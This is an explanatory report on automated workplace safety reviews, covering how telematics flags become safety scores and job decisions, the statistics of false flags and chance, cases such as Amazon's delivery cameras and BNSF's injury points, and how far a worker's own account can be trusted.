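# Human oversight and worker testimony in automated workplace safety reviews

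## How safety data about a worker becomes a decision about their job

An automated workplace safety review uses data from cameras, vehicle sensors, wearable devices or incident records to assess how safely someone works. The assessment can lead to a decision about that person's job, from a coaching session to dismissal. These reviews are part of a wider practice that researchers call algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work* (Atkinson and Collins, 2024) defines it as the use of technology to manage a workforce remotely, with data collection and surveillance used to inform automated or semi-automated decisions.

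An event on the road or the factory floor leads to a decision about a worker's job in several steps. A sensor or a person reports the event, and software records it as a *flag*, a single event that counts as unsafe, such as hard braking or a missing helmet. A formula combines a worker's flags over a period into a *safety index*, a single number that vendors usually call a score. The employer sets a *threshold*, the value at which a review or a penalty starts. A *reviewer*, the person who examines the system's output, looks at the case, and a consequence follows. Some employers skip steps and issue a reprimand after a single flag.

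### From an event to a flag

Vehicle cameras are the most familiar source of flags. In May 2025, cameras in a truck recorded a driver for SYSCO Canada, a food distributor, failing to stop at a stop sign in an industrial park. The company dismissed him the next month, and an arbitrator upheld the dismissal, according to HRD's *Safety trumps progressive discipline as arbitrator upholds firing for safety violation*. Footage shows fairly plainly whether a truck stopped, but it is harder to tell what a driver is doing with her hands. In Fortune (2023), an Amazon delivery driver described a colleague who scratched his beard and received a violation for being on the phone, which he and others then disputed. Amazon replied that the cameras are only for safety.

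Some employers use cameras to detect a missing helmet or vest, but much simpler sensors can also monitor the use of safety equipment. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *EAF GPS related Progressive Discipline* (2025) counts it as a violation when a vehicle passes 20 miles an hour with the seat belt unfastened and the tracking system sends an alert. The penalty is a letter of reprimand and a computer-based safety course the first time, a 40-hour suspension the second time and dismissal the third.

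Fatigue is different because often only the driver knows about it. *Fleets, cameras, and AI* (Scirica, 2026) lists AI fatigue tracking and dual-facing dashcams among the tools that trucking fleets now use. Without a monitor, an employer may depend on the driver's own report. *FWC upholds driver dismissal over microsleep event*, published by Owner Driver, describes a dump-truck driver at a BHP mine in Australia who had a microsleep in 2018, touched the bank at the edge of the haul road and drove on for about two kilometres before stopping. He eventually reported it, but BHP dismissed him after finding that he had failed to report the incident properly and preserve the scene. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, upheld the dismissal. A fatigue monitor is meant to record such an event without waiting for the driver to report it.

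A safety index can be built from incident records, without sensors. BNSF, an American freight railway, once kept a Personal Performance Index, which assigned points against employees for injuries they suffered at work. The points could lead to enrolment in an Employee Review Process, a programme of extra safety counselling and testing. BNSF had stopped using the index by the end of August 2012. It confirmed this the following January in the *Accord Regarding BNSF Policies*, an agreement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, while denying any wrongdoing.

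### From flags to a consequence

Verizon Connect, which sells trackers and cameras to companies that run vehicle fleets, says its software starts every driver at a score of 100 each week and subtracts points for the unsafe behaviours it detects. The size of each deduction depends on how the system classified the event, how often the behaviour occurred and how strongly the vendor's model links that behaviour to later collisions. Hard braking, tailgating and speeding lose a driver more points than smoking does.

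The vendor attaches some warnings to this number. Managers should not use it to compare drivers, because cameras differ in what they can detect. The software also tries to recognise when a driver braked or swerved to avoid an animal or another vehicle. It tags these events as having an external cause, and a safety manager should then review them. Verizon Connect advises customers to check all safety data with the driver, in case the "unsafe" behaviour prevented an accident. So even on the vendor's own description the chain has a gap in it that only a conversation can fill. (How much else a score misses is a large subject of its own.)

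Verizon Connect suggests a score of 85 as a useful goal and reports that drivers below it are twice as likely to have a collision in the near future. A goal like this becomes a threshold when an employer attaches rewards or consequences to it. Gulf Coast Underground set a minimum score for every driver, according to a case study by the National Safety Council, an American non-profit. It rewarded the top performers, planned support for drivers below the minimum and set consequences for those who stayed below it.

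The consequence can also fall on the driver's employer. In 2021 Entrepreneur reported that camera events helped to sort Amazon's delivery drivers into bands from "poor" to "fantastic". The contractors who employ the drivers could earn certain bonuses only if their drivers' combined weekly scores reached the top band. Such a rule gives a contractor reason to dispute wrong flags, but also to get rid of drivers who are flagged often.

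Some employers use a table to set out the discipline that can follow a safety alert. New York City's *Telematics Alert and Disciplinary Matrix* (2026) covers alerts from telematics, the data a vehicle transmits about its position and movement. Driving 20 miles an hour or more over the limit, for any length of time, "may result" in a counselling memo, a letter of reprimand or further discipline. The word "may" gives supervisors some discretion. Arizona's seat-belt rule sets one penalty for each repetition, so as written it leaves much less. A driver with a good explanation for the third alert would need to find someone willing and entitled to override the prescribed penalty.

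### A driver below the threshold

In an invented but ordinary case, a delivery driver's van carries a camera and a tracker. Over one scoring period the system records seven flags against her, five for hard braking and two for using a phone at the wheel. Her score falls below her employer's threshold and a review begins.

She gives her *account*, her testimony of what happened and why. She says that children ran out near a school, on a route her employer had just assigned to her. She also says that the "phone" was her parcel scanner and that she had reported that the van's brakes were faulty.

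Each explanation affects the record differently. If children ran out, the tracker measured the braking correctly and she was right to brake hard. If she was holding a scanner, the software mislabelled what the camera captured, although handling a scanner in a moving van might be unsafe too. If she had reported bad brakes, some of the responsibility moves to whoever received the report and left the van on the road. That report may be in a maintenance log that the scoring software does not use. It would then be an *unrecorded fact*, meaning one that bears on the decision but is not in the system's data and cannot be inferred from them.

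Her account is also incomplete. She has not said how many of the five braking events happened near the school, and it is unclear whether the brakes contributed to any of them.

### Two purposes in one review

A manager who sits down with this driver may be trying to find out why the van kept braking hard and stop it from happening again, perhaps with a different route, a repair or a cradle for the scanner. Or the manager may be deciding whether to warn her, suspend her or let the matter drop. Whether she was at fault is the most important question in that decision, though it hardly matters for a repair.

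Employers often run both inquiries in one meeting. *506 Telematics Coaching* (2025), a policy for drivers at the American company Massey Services, makes coaching part of the driver's daily check-in. Managers review safety events and telematics data with the driver to raise awareness and address concerns, and they can then assign self-coaching or formal training or, when necessary, issue disciplinary action. Refusing coaching can also put a driver's job at risk. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario worker fired for refusal to participate in safety coaching process* describes how an Ontario arbitrator upheld Waste Management Canada's dismissal of a long-serving driver who had refused to take full part in its safety coaching and had been insubordinate in disciplinary meetings.

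Suppose the delivery driver did scan a parcel while the van was still rolling, because the day's route left her no time to do it parked. The employer needs to know this to fix the route, but by saying so she also admits fault. If she cannot tell whether she is answering a safety inquiry or a disciplinary one, it is prudent for her to say as little as possible.

Workers can learn to be cautious about reporting injuries from what happens to colleagues. An Australian bus driver reported a workplace injury in May 2024, and during the investigation his employer found CCTV footage of him using his phone while driving, according to FairWorkMate's *[2025] FWC 142* (2025), a summary of his unfair-dismissal case. The Fair Work Commission's *Manjeet Singh v CDC NSW Region 4 Pty Ltd T/A CDC NSW* (2025) records that he had worked there since 2007 and that the company described his dismissal in August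 2024 as summary. Using a phone while driving a bus is dangerous, and an employer can hardly ignore such footage. But another driver at the same depot with a sore shoulder might reasonably conclude that reporting an injury can lead the employer to check CCTV footage of the person who reported it.

Similarly, but on a larger scale, OSHA alleged that BNSF's policies, including its injury points, discouraged workers from reporting injuries. David Michaels, then head of the agency, argued that unreported injuries endanger everyone else, because employers "do not learn of and correct dangerous conditions" that have already hurt someone. The U.S. Department of Labor's *BNSF Railway Co. signs accord with US Labor Departments OSHA* reports that BNSF took about 400 workers out of the review programme during the negotiations and shortened the probation of 136 workers who were serving longer terms because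 they had been injured. Between August 2007 and September 2012 OSHA received 1,206 whistleblower complaints under the railway safety law, and more than 60 per cent of them alleged retaliation for reporting an injury.

These were complaints rather than findings, and their number can't show how many injuries went unreported. But the mechanism is plausible enough that an employer who says it doesn't affect its own workers should bear the burden of proof.

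Completely separating coaching from discipline can leave other road users at risk when a manager learns in a coaching session that a driver habitually texts at the wheel. The BNSF accord took a middle course. The railway kept its power to discipline, but it could no longer enrol someone in the review programme because they had reported an injury, and it had to give each person it enrolled the reason in writing.

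### Where the human stands

A *decision support* system produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. A *solely automated decision* is one in which no person plays a meaningful part, even if someone formally signs it. In the ordinary sense, *meaningful human review* requires someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Legislators and courts have set their own tests for telling the two kinds of decision apart.

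Outside platform work such as ride-hailing, most algorithmic management systems support decisions rather than make them, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025). This study of Amazon warehouses, based on two years of fieldwork and 16 interviews with workers, reports that the technology is unusually hard on individuals in warehouses, where managers use algorithmic scores as a basis for sanctions or termination. It also found discrepancies between the work the system tracked and the work people had actually done, which took human intervention to resolve.

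Atkinson and Collins describe an Amazon warehouse manager's role as carrying out the algorithm's recommendations rather than exercising independent judgement. They wrote for a labour-movement think tank, and Amazon would presumably describe the role differently. But if Atkinson and Collins are right, a system formally classed as decision support can still produce solely automated decisions.

It also matters when a person reviews the case. The review can come before the decision takes effect. BNSF agreed to consult a senior manager and a company lawyer before disciplining a worker over an incident in which the worker had reported an injury. The review can also come after the penalty has begun. Atkinson and Collins describe Uber's software as issuing warnings and then a "log off" penalty, without human intervention, to drivers who break its rules on accepting and cancelling trips. By the time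 anyone reviews that penalty, the driver has already lost work. Or a person may review the case only on appeal, if the worker brings a *contestation*, a formal challenge to the decision or the data behind it.

If a person reviews the delivery driver's case before the decision, she explains the school and the scanner while she still has her shifts. If the review comes afterwards, she is already suspended when she explains them, and the reviewer would have to reverse the suspension rather than decline to impose it. If a person reviews the case only on appeal, nobody hears about the brakes unless she knows she can object and does so in time.

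Having a person review a case early guarantees little by itself. When Uber's software detects apparent fraud or misuse of the app, a human Risk Team investigates before it deactivates the account. But Atkinson and Collins call the team's decision not much more than a "symbolic act", and the team does not have to discuss the matter with the driver first.

### How common such systems are

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-caps, the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of these firms use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21 per cent plan to. The figure for performance and productivity monitoring was 36 per cent.

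EUbusiness presents the 36 per cent as a share of all the firms interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents it as a share of the firms that already use the tools. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes monitoring as one of the firms' current applications. The Brussels Times' version fits the other numbers better, because the survey puts use in customer service at 47 per cent, which cannot be a share of all firms if only 42 per cent use the tools for anything. On that reading, about 15 per cent of the surveyed firms monitor performance this way.

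A 2024 survey of workers gives a figure of a similar order of magnitude, though it counts people instead of firms. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) that 19 per cent of employees in the survey said a computer program monitors their performance. Transport and storage is among the sectors where algorithmic management is most common. The number of people who work under a safety index is unknown, because neither survey counts safety scoring separately and the Commission's leaves out the largest employers.

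The Commission also asked companies who decides. Ninety per cent said that people do, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. These answers come from employers and do not show how closely the person deciding examined the case. If a manager confirmed the delivery driver's suspension without opening her account of the school, the scanner and the brakes, her employer could still truthfully answer that a person had decided.

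## What a safety index measures and what it leaves out

Most safety indexes are rates. Software weights a driver's flags, divides by the miles or hours driven and subtracts the result from 100. Each step involves a choice that can move a driver across a threshold, and the employer makes several of these choices.

### How the formula works

Samsara, which sells cameras and trackers to vehicle fleets, publishes its formula. The score is 100 minus the combined impact of all unsafe behaviours, and for most behaviours the impact is:

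impact = (number of events × weight) ÷ (miles driven ÷ 1,000)

The formula divides by driving time instead of distance for following too closely and inattentive driving. Its speeding component depends on the share of driving time spent speeding.

Suppose the delivery driver's employer uses this formula with a threshold of 85 and invented weights of 2 for hard braking and 5 for phone use. She drove 1,000 miles. Her five braking flags take 10 points off her score and her two phone flags take off another 10, so she scores 80 and a review begins. If she had driven 2,000 miles with the same seven flags, she would have lost only 10 points and scored 90, which would not have triggered a review.

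Samsara derives its default weights from a mix of its customers' fleets, but an employer can set its own or let the software recalibrate them using data from the employer's vehicles. If this employer cut the weight for phone use from 5 to 2, the driver's score would rise to 86 without any change in her driving. The software also recalculates old scores with the new weights, unless the employer chooses to keep the originals. A reviewer who opens the case in June may therefore see a different score from the one that triggered it in April.

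Another optional setting lets employers apply multipliers to flags that occur in heavy traffic, in bad weather or near hazards. The preset multipliers make a flag count 5, 15 or 25 per cent more against the driver. One argument for this is that harsh braking is more dangerous on a wet road. But heavy traffic also gives careful drivers more reasons to brake hard.

Dividing by miles is fairer to people who drive a lot than a plain count, but it works badly over short distances. With a weight of 2, a single braking flag in someone's first 50 miles would lower their score by 40 points. Verizon Connect gives no score to a driver who covered less than 15.5 miles in a week, and Motive, another vendor, waits for 100 miles. Miles are also a crude measure of exposure to danger. A van passes far more junctions, parked cars and schools in 50 miles of town deliveries than in 50 miles of motorway driving,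 so two equally careful drivers can collect flags at different rates.

Vendors disagree about whether safety scores are good enough to compare drivers. Motive says in *What is Safety Score?* that counting events per 1,000 miles ensures "fair comparisons". But it leaves distraction and phone use out of the score when a van has only a road-facing camera, so a driver who texts can outscore one who doesn't. Verizon Connect tells managers not to compare drivers at all. It says scores also differ because of the detection settings the employer has switched on, privacy covers and device faults, among other things. It also gives each driver a second score, which is calculated differently and uses only data from the tracker.

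Verizon Connect has the stronger argument. Its advice implies, though its customers may not notice, that an employer who starts a review whenever anyone falls below 85 is comparing drivers with each other, even if no manager ever ranks them. Samsara also warns that employers should never decide hiring, dismissal, pay, routes or hours by the score alone.

Verizon Connect reports that drivers in the bottom quarter of their fleet's safety scores had over half of the collisions, and drivers in the bottom half had 80 per cent. But collisions are rare, so a score can predict them across a fleet even if most low scorers never have one. If 1 in 100 drivers scoring above 85 had a collision in some period, and drivers scoring below 85 had twice that risk, 2 in 100 of the lower scorers would have a collision and 98 would not.

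A low score can mislead a reviewer for three reasons. The flag may be false because the driver never did what the software recorded. She may have done it, but the record leaves out why. Or the flags may all be accurate, but the total depends largely on something other than safe driving, such as the route, luck or people's willingness to report. It helps to know which problem applies, because footage that exposes a false flag won't reveal a fault in the brakes.

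### False flags

Suppose software monitors 1,000 moments of driving, and the driver breaks a rule in 10 of them. The software has a *sensitivity* of 95 per cent, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of violations, and a *specificity* of 99 per cent, meaning that it leaves 99 per cent of moments without a violation unflagged. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 violations and 9.9 of the other 990 moments. Slightly more than half of the flags are false, although the software rarely misses a violation or flags a moment without one.

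Because false flags come from moments when a driver broke no rule, they make up a larger share of a careful driver's flags. If a driver breaks a rule in 1 moment out of 1,000, the software produces about one true flag and ten false ones. If a driver breaks a rule in 100 of those moments, the same software produces 95 true flags and 9 false ones. A manager who learned to trust the flags by reviewing the depot's worst driver will therefore be wrong most of the time when trusting flags about its best driver.

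Vendors tend to advertise a single accuracy figure, which doesn't show any of this. Motive says it detects more than 15 kinds of safety event with "up to 99% accuracy". In the example above, software that never flagged anything would classify 990 of every 1,000 moments correctly, so it would also be 99 per cent accurate.

Motive employs more than 400 people to watch every video its software flags as a safety event and remove false positives before a manager sees them. The company deliberately flags possible collisions broadly, so its staff review over 100 possible crashes for every real one. Motive acknowledges that false positives cause employers to punish drivers "for mistakes they didn't make", though it has a reason to emphasize this problem because it sells the review service.

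Sean Ritchie, an executive at another vendor, Solera Fleet Solutions, said that even the best systems trigger about 10 per cent false positives and that most trigger more, according to FleetOwner's *Are artificial safety nets setting you up for a fall?* (2025). He seems to mean a tenth of all flags, since he then warned against fleets wasting 10 per cent of their time. That would be much lower than the half in the worked example. He also cited internal Solera research, which found that video systems relying on AI alone miss a third of risks. He too has a product to sell, but if that figure is roughly right, a high score is weaker evidence of safe driving than it looks.

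### Accurate flags without a cause

Some vendors try to record causes. When an event in Samsara's system is labelled "defensive driving", the software ignores the negative behaviour and counts the defensive driving in the driver's favour. This could help the delivery driver near the school if the road-facing camera captured the children. It can't help with the brakes, because the cameras don't record maintenance history.

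Crash records have the same weakness on a much larger scale. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, calculates a Crash Indicator for each company and uses it to decide whom to investigate. The raw count includes every reported crash that killed someone, sent someone for immediate medical treatment or left a vehicle in need of a tow. A truck that was waiting at a red light when a drunk driver hit it counts as much as a truck that ran the light. FMCSA's *Crash Weighting Analysis* (2015) attributes this to the data the states send the agency, which include only part of each police report and nothing about the company's role in the crash.

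The agency now runs a programme that restores some of these facts. A company or driver can ask it to decide whether a crash was preventable. FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2024) defines a crash as preventable if a driver with normal judgement and foresight could have foreseen and avoided it without risking another mishap. The applicant must supply the police report and "compelling evidence". If the agency finds that the crash was not preventable, it drops the crash from the Crash Indicator and adds the finding to the driver's pre-employment screening record. The crash stays on the public website, in a separate table.

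Applicants nearly always win. FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program Quarterly Statistics* (2026) lists 109,644 requests up to 26 June 2026, of which the agency turned away 27,970 as ineligible. It had decided 74,513:

| Finding | Crashes | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Not preventable | 71,446 | 95.9% |
| Preventable | 1,245 | 1.7% |
| Undecided | 1,822 | 2.4% |

The crashes in the programme are not a representative sample, so the results do not show that truck drivers could have prevented almost none of their crashes. Companies choose which crashes to submit and have little reason to submit one that their driver caused. The programme also accepts only 21 types of crash, and most of the types describe a truck that someone else hit. Crashes in which another vehicle hit the truck from behind account for 39 per cent of the decisions. The last type covers any crash that the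 applicant has on video. The agency found 91 per cent of these not preventable, but companies presumably submit a video when it helps them.

The figure is lower in a sample that companies did not choose. For its 2015 analysis, FMCSA collected 10,892 police reports, nearly all on fatal crashes, and asked reviewers to identify the immediate reason for each crash. The reviewers did not assign it to the truck or bus in 60.8 per cent of cases, and assigned it to the driver in 33.7 per cent. Causing a crash is not quite the same as being able to prevent it, and fatal crashes may differ from others. Still, 61 per cent is a better guess than 96 at how often the other party or the surroundings were to blame, and it is high enough that a raw crash count is a poor measure of fault.

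Ignoring fault did little to weaken the Crash Indicator's forecasts. Companies above the agency's threshold later had a crash rate 85 per cent higher than the national average. When FMCSA removed crashes that the company had not caused, or gave them less weight, the crash rate of the companies it singled out changed by only −1.3 to +0.7 per cent. This was a weak test, because the agency had information on fault for less than a fifth of the crashes. When it used only fatal crashes, and had this information for more than three quarters of them, removing those the company had not caused improved the forecast by 1.8 to 5 per cent.

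A plausible explanation is that a company whose trucks drive mostly in dense traffic will have more crashes of every kind, including those that other people cause, and will keep having them the next year. A raw crash count can therefore be a sensible guide to which company an inspector should visit first, but it is a much worse guide to whether a particular driver did anything wrong.

The programme also depends on someone having the time to apply. Fleets of more than 500 vehicles account for 43 per cent of the decisions, and fleets of five or fewer for 5 per cent. One company has submitted 2,039 requests. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, argued that after years of such one-sided results FMCSA should review crashes itself without waiting for a request. The agency refused because it has no direct access to police reports. It has looked into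 speeding up the work, and *AI and Decision Support Systems for Crash Preventability PAR Processing* (2024) describes ways to automate reading the police reports that applicants send in.

### How many flags chance produces

Even if every flag were accurate and every driver equally safe, some drivers would have bad months. Suppose each driver in a fleet averages 2 flags a month and flags occur independently. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability that a driver gets exactly *k* flags in a month as 2^*k* × e^−2 ÷ *k*!. The probabilities for 0 to 4 flags add up to 0.947, which leaves a 0.053 chance of 5 or more, so about 5 in every 100 drivers will reach 5 flags in a given month by chance alone.

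An employer with 200 such drivers and a threshold of 5 flags would review ten or eleven of them every month, and nearly half would cross the threshold at least once in a year. Most would get fewer flags the month after their review because their average is still 2, and the employer might well conclude that the coaching had worked.

If 2 flags per scoring period were normal for the delivery driver, she would reach 7 by chance only about once in 220 periods, so something probably changed. She says that her route and her brakes did. If drivers on the new route average 5 flags, about a quarter of them would get 7 or more in any period, and her count would be unremarkable. A reviewer can check this by looking up how many flags other drivers got on the same streets.

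### Injury rates and the injuries nobody reports

Injuries are much rarer than hard braking, so luck affects an injury index far more. American companies have long measured safety by the total recordable incident rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours of work (roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year). An injury is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps the person off work.

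Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested how well the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) measures safety. Ten construction companies gave them 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked. For each company, they fitted several statistical models to past rates, kept the best-fitting one and checked how well it estimated rates that had not been used to fit it. They then used simulations to judge how much of the result was random. They concluded that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the rate is random. Past rates predicted later ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, and the rate had no discernible association with deaths.

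A calculation from the same study makes this less surprising. A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours would report a rate of 1.00. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that one injury, runs from 0.18 to 5.66. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 to even one decimal place.

Hallowell and colleagues report 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right because it would mean about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies in each of the 15 years. They may have meant billion, which would give a more believable 109,000. In an earlier version they published in 2020, the key takeaways give 17 years of data, but the method section gives 15. "Random" here means that a model built on past rates could not predict the next one. Someone who knew about a new foreman or a broken guardrail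 might do better. The confidence intervals don't depend on any of this, and they are enough to show that a year's injury rate is very noisy for all but the largest employers.

The injury rate is even noisier for one person, because a full-time worker would need a century to accumulate 200,000 hours. At a rate of 1.00, about 10 in every 1,000 equally careful workers will have a recordable injury this year, and injury points like BNSF's old ones would go only to those ten. Hallowell and colleagues recommend measurements that employers can collect much more often. Camera flags have this advantage over injury records, whatever their other faults.

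Penalizing workers for injuries creates a further problem, because an injury count can fall either when fewer people get hurt or when fewer of them report it. Suppose two depots have ten injuries each. Workers at the first report nine, while workers at the second, where an injury brings points and a disciplinary meeting, report five. The second depot looks almost twice as safe, but it is probably more dangerous because its managers have heard about only half of what needs fixing. OSHA objected to BNSF's policies on these grounds.

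Managers face the same temptation when their bonuses depend on the count. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists under-reporting and "case management" among the injury rate's faults. Case management can mean good care for an injured worker, but also steering treatment so that the injury never becomes recordable. The Safety Mag's *Three key problems with that one safety metric* argues that the rate should never drive a consequential decision, and cites Jacob and Levitt's 2003 study of teachers who cheated on their pupils' tests.

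Cameras and trackers can record incidents that nobody reports, but some of Amazon's drivers have covered their camera lenses.

### Amazon's delivery vans

In February 2021 Amazon announced that it would put cameras made by Netradyne in its delivery vans. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) draws on interviews with six drivers in five states and the owner of a delivery company in Washington state, and on internal documents about how Amazon scored the contractors who employ the drivers. By the time it was published, more than half of Amazon's American delivery fleet had the cameras.

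Some of the flags that drivers disputed were false. The software mistook yield signs for stop signs, and one driver described flags for a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. It also flagged drivers as distracted when they checked a side mirror before changing lanes. Other flags were accurate but did not record the cause. Netradyne's system recorded a violation whenever a van was 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front, which is about eight metres at 30 miles an hour. A driver in Los Angeles said that other cars cut in front of him every time he needed to turn right, which left him too close for a moment.

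The documents show that contractors had little room for such errors. To earn the top rating of "fantastic", a contractor typically had to stay at or below 5 following-distance events per 100 trips. If a trip is one driver's shift, a company with 20 drivers working five days a week makes 100 trips a week. One driver who gets cut off once a day would use up the whole company's allowance. Distraction had a similar limit. The limit for signs and signals was looser, at 50 events per 100 trips, but each red-light violation counted as ten events. Safety and compliance together made up 40 per cent of the contractor's score.

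One contractor said Amazon paid an extra 15 cents per package to companies rated "fantastic", which can come to thousands of dollars a week. The owner in Washington said a company without the bonus goes out of business. Contractors passed the pressure on to their drivers. One texted its drivers that anyone with a single Netradyne event would automatically lose their incentive pay. A former driver in Texas said he won prizes such as rain jackets until the cameras arrived.

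An Amazon spokesperson said that a team of employees manually reviewed every event that a contractor appealed, so that errors would not affect drivers or their companies. The company also said that a successful appeal removed the event from the contractor's scorecard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*. But four drivers and the owner in Washington told Vice that contractors could not appeal in most circumstances. One driver's company asked Amazon for the images behind his flags and got no answer. The owner thought appeals were futile, given the number of events, the work of reviewing them and the low chance of success. Both accounts could be true if Amazon carefully reviewed the few appeals it received.

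Amazon's main defence was that the cameras worked. Its spokesperson said that accidents had fallen by 48 per cent since the company installed them, stop-sign and signal violations by 77 per cent and distracted driving by 75 per cent. ExtremeTech's *AI Is Penalizing Amazon Delivery Drivers for Errors They Aren't Making* (2021) objected that nobody outside the company knew how it had collected the earlier figures. It also suggested that drivers might be adapting to the camera instead of driving more safely. Vice's interviews offer some evidence of this. Several drivers had begun to stop twice at stop signs, once for the camera and once further on where they could see the crossing traffic. A driver in Kentucky said that most of his colleagues covered the cameras with stickers.

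The fall in accidents is harder to dismiss, since a driver can't avoid a collision by putting a sticker on a lens. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the cameras caused the fall, but one of anything like that size would mean many fewer injured people. Seven interviews are also too few to establish how common false flags were, especially as people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. The cameras may well have both prevented crashes and cost some careful drivers their bonuses.

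The cameras have since spread. Fortune reported in 2023 that campaigners had failed to stop their introduction in Britain, and cited a report by The Information that Amazon could dismiss drivers for too many violations. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, describes the Netradyne cameras as still in use in November 2026 and puts the number of American delivery drivers at 250,000. The scoring also seems to have become stricter. In *Change Change Change*, Delivery Hub, a consultancy that advises the contractors, quotes an Amazon announcement of new scorecard thresholds from May 2025 and complains that there is "no longer any wiggle room".

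One of the complaints from 2021 may be weaker now. In Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), a former driver who is hostile to the system writes that it now sends the video of an alleged violation to the driver as well as to Amazon and the contractor. The driver can then at least point to the yield sign in the footage. The former driver also expects Amazon's new camera glasses to extend the monitoring to the walk from the van to the door. Amazon denies any such aim. Constantin (2026) quotes the company in *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* as saying that the intent "has never been stuff like surveillance".

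None of these reports gives the share of flags that are wrong, the figure a reviewer would most need. Netradyne has begun selling AI agents that automate coaching and incident response, according to FleetOwner's *Netradyne unveils AI platform to improve fleet safety and operations* (2026). For many drivers, the coaching session is the first chance to explain to someone that another car cut in. If an employer automates that session too, the driver may have to file an appeal before a person hears that explanation.

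## What a worker's account adds and how far it can be trusted

When a driver explains her safety flags, she may report something no sensor picked up, give a reason for what she did, dispute the measurement or ask for leniency. Each of these needs a different check, and most don't contradict the data, though a manager may hear them all as "her side of the story".

### What an account can contain

The delivery driver says she reported faulty brakes. The camera and the tracker can't show whether she did, because neither has access to the maintenance log.

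The driver agrees that she braked hard, and her statement about the children explains why. A road-facing camera may have filmed the children, but it couldn't have recorded what she expected them to do next.

When she says that the "phone" was a parcel scanner, she challenges the measurement. Either she was holding a phone or she wasn't.

She hasn't asked for leniency so far. Suppose she adds that she has driven for the company for six years without a collision, and that she had been on the new route for only four days. These facts don't change what happened near the school, but they are relevant to what the employer should do about it.

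| What the driver says | What it contributes | Does it contradict the data? | Where a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reported faulty brakes | A fact outside the sensors' range | No | Maintenance log, or whoever took the report |
| Children ran out | A reason for an action | No | Road-facing footage, other drivers' flags on that street |
| The "phone" was a scanner | A challenge to the measurement | Yes | Driver-facing footage, the times of her scans |
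| Six years without a collision | A ground for leniency | No | Personnel file |

Only the driver's statement about the scanner requires a manager to choose between her word and the computer, so a manager who sees the whole review as that choice has misunderstood most of it.

An account is different from an *explanation*, in which the employer tells the worker which flags lowered her score, by how much, and where the threshold lies. An employer can give a driver a detailed printout of her seven flags without asking what happened. She still needs the printout, because she could not know from her score of 80 alone that the software had labelled her scanner as a phone. An account is also different from an *appeal*, which asks someone to change a decision. A driver can win an appeal without giving an account, for instance by showing that the employer used the wrong threshold.

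### Whether to believe someone by default

Suppose the footage is gone and the manager has only the driver's word that children ran out. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether someone's word is enough reason to believe them.

*Reductionists* think that it isn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines the view, a hearer needs positive reasons to think that the speaker's testimony is reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated "defeaters", meaning evidence that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. The view goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). But Hume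 thought that people trust witnesses because experience has taught them that witnesses are usually right, and that they should trust them only as far as that experience goes.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that trust comes first. Small children believe what adults tell them long before they can check whether adults are reliable. Reid thought this tendency was natural, and that it works because people also naturally tend to tell the truth. His successors, the *anti-reductionists*, hold that a listener doesn't need positive reasons to believe a speaker, as long as there are no defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt what the speaker says.

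The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady made the best-known argument for this side. If "experience" means what one person has checked for herself, it is far too little to support all the testimony she relies on, since most people have never verified even their own date of birth. If it means everyone's combined experience, she knows about it mainly because other people told her, so the justification is circular. Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory, according to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*. A reductionist can reply that a manager only has to decide whether to believe this driver about this street, not justify trust in testimony as a whole.

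A manager who follows Hume would ask what evidence she has besides the driver's word. She might find the brake report in the log, or learn that other drivers brake hard outside the same school. If she finds nothing, she shouldn't believe the driver, but she also shouldn't conclude that the driver is lying. She would have five braking events and no explanation for them, which doesn't justify a finding that the driver braked for no good reason.

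The same standard applies to the score. The manager has probably never tested the software, and she believes it can recognise a phone because the vendor told her so, which is also testimony. If she wants independent reasons to believe the driver, she should want them for the vendor's claim too, and she could get some by watching a sample of flagged clips herself.

A manager who follows Reid may believe the driver unless there is a reason to doubt her. If her wish to keep her job were reason enough, managers could not trust workers by default in any disciplinary case. Her low score is no reason to doubt what she says about the brakes, because it contains no information about them. The phone flag is a reason to doubt what she says about the scanner, but how strong a reason depends on how often such flags are false. For a careful driver, half of them or more may be false.

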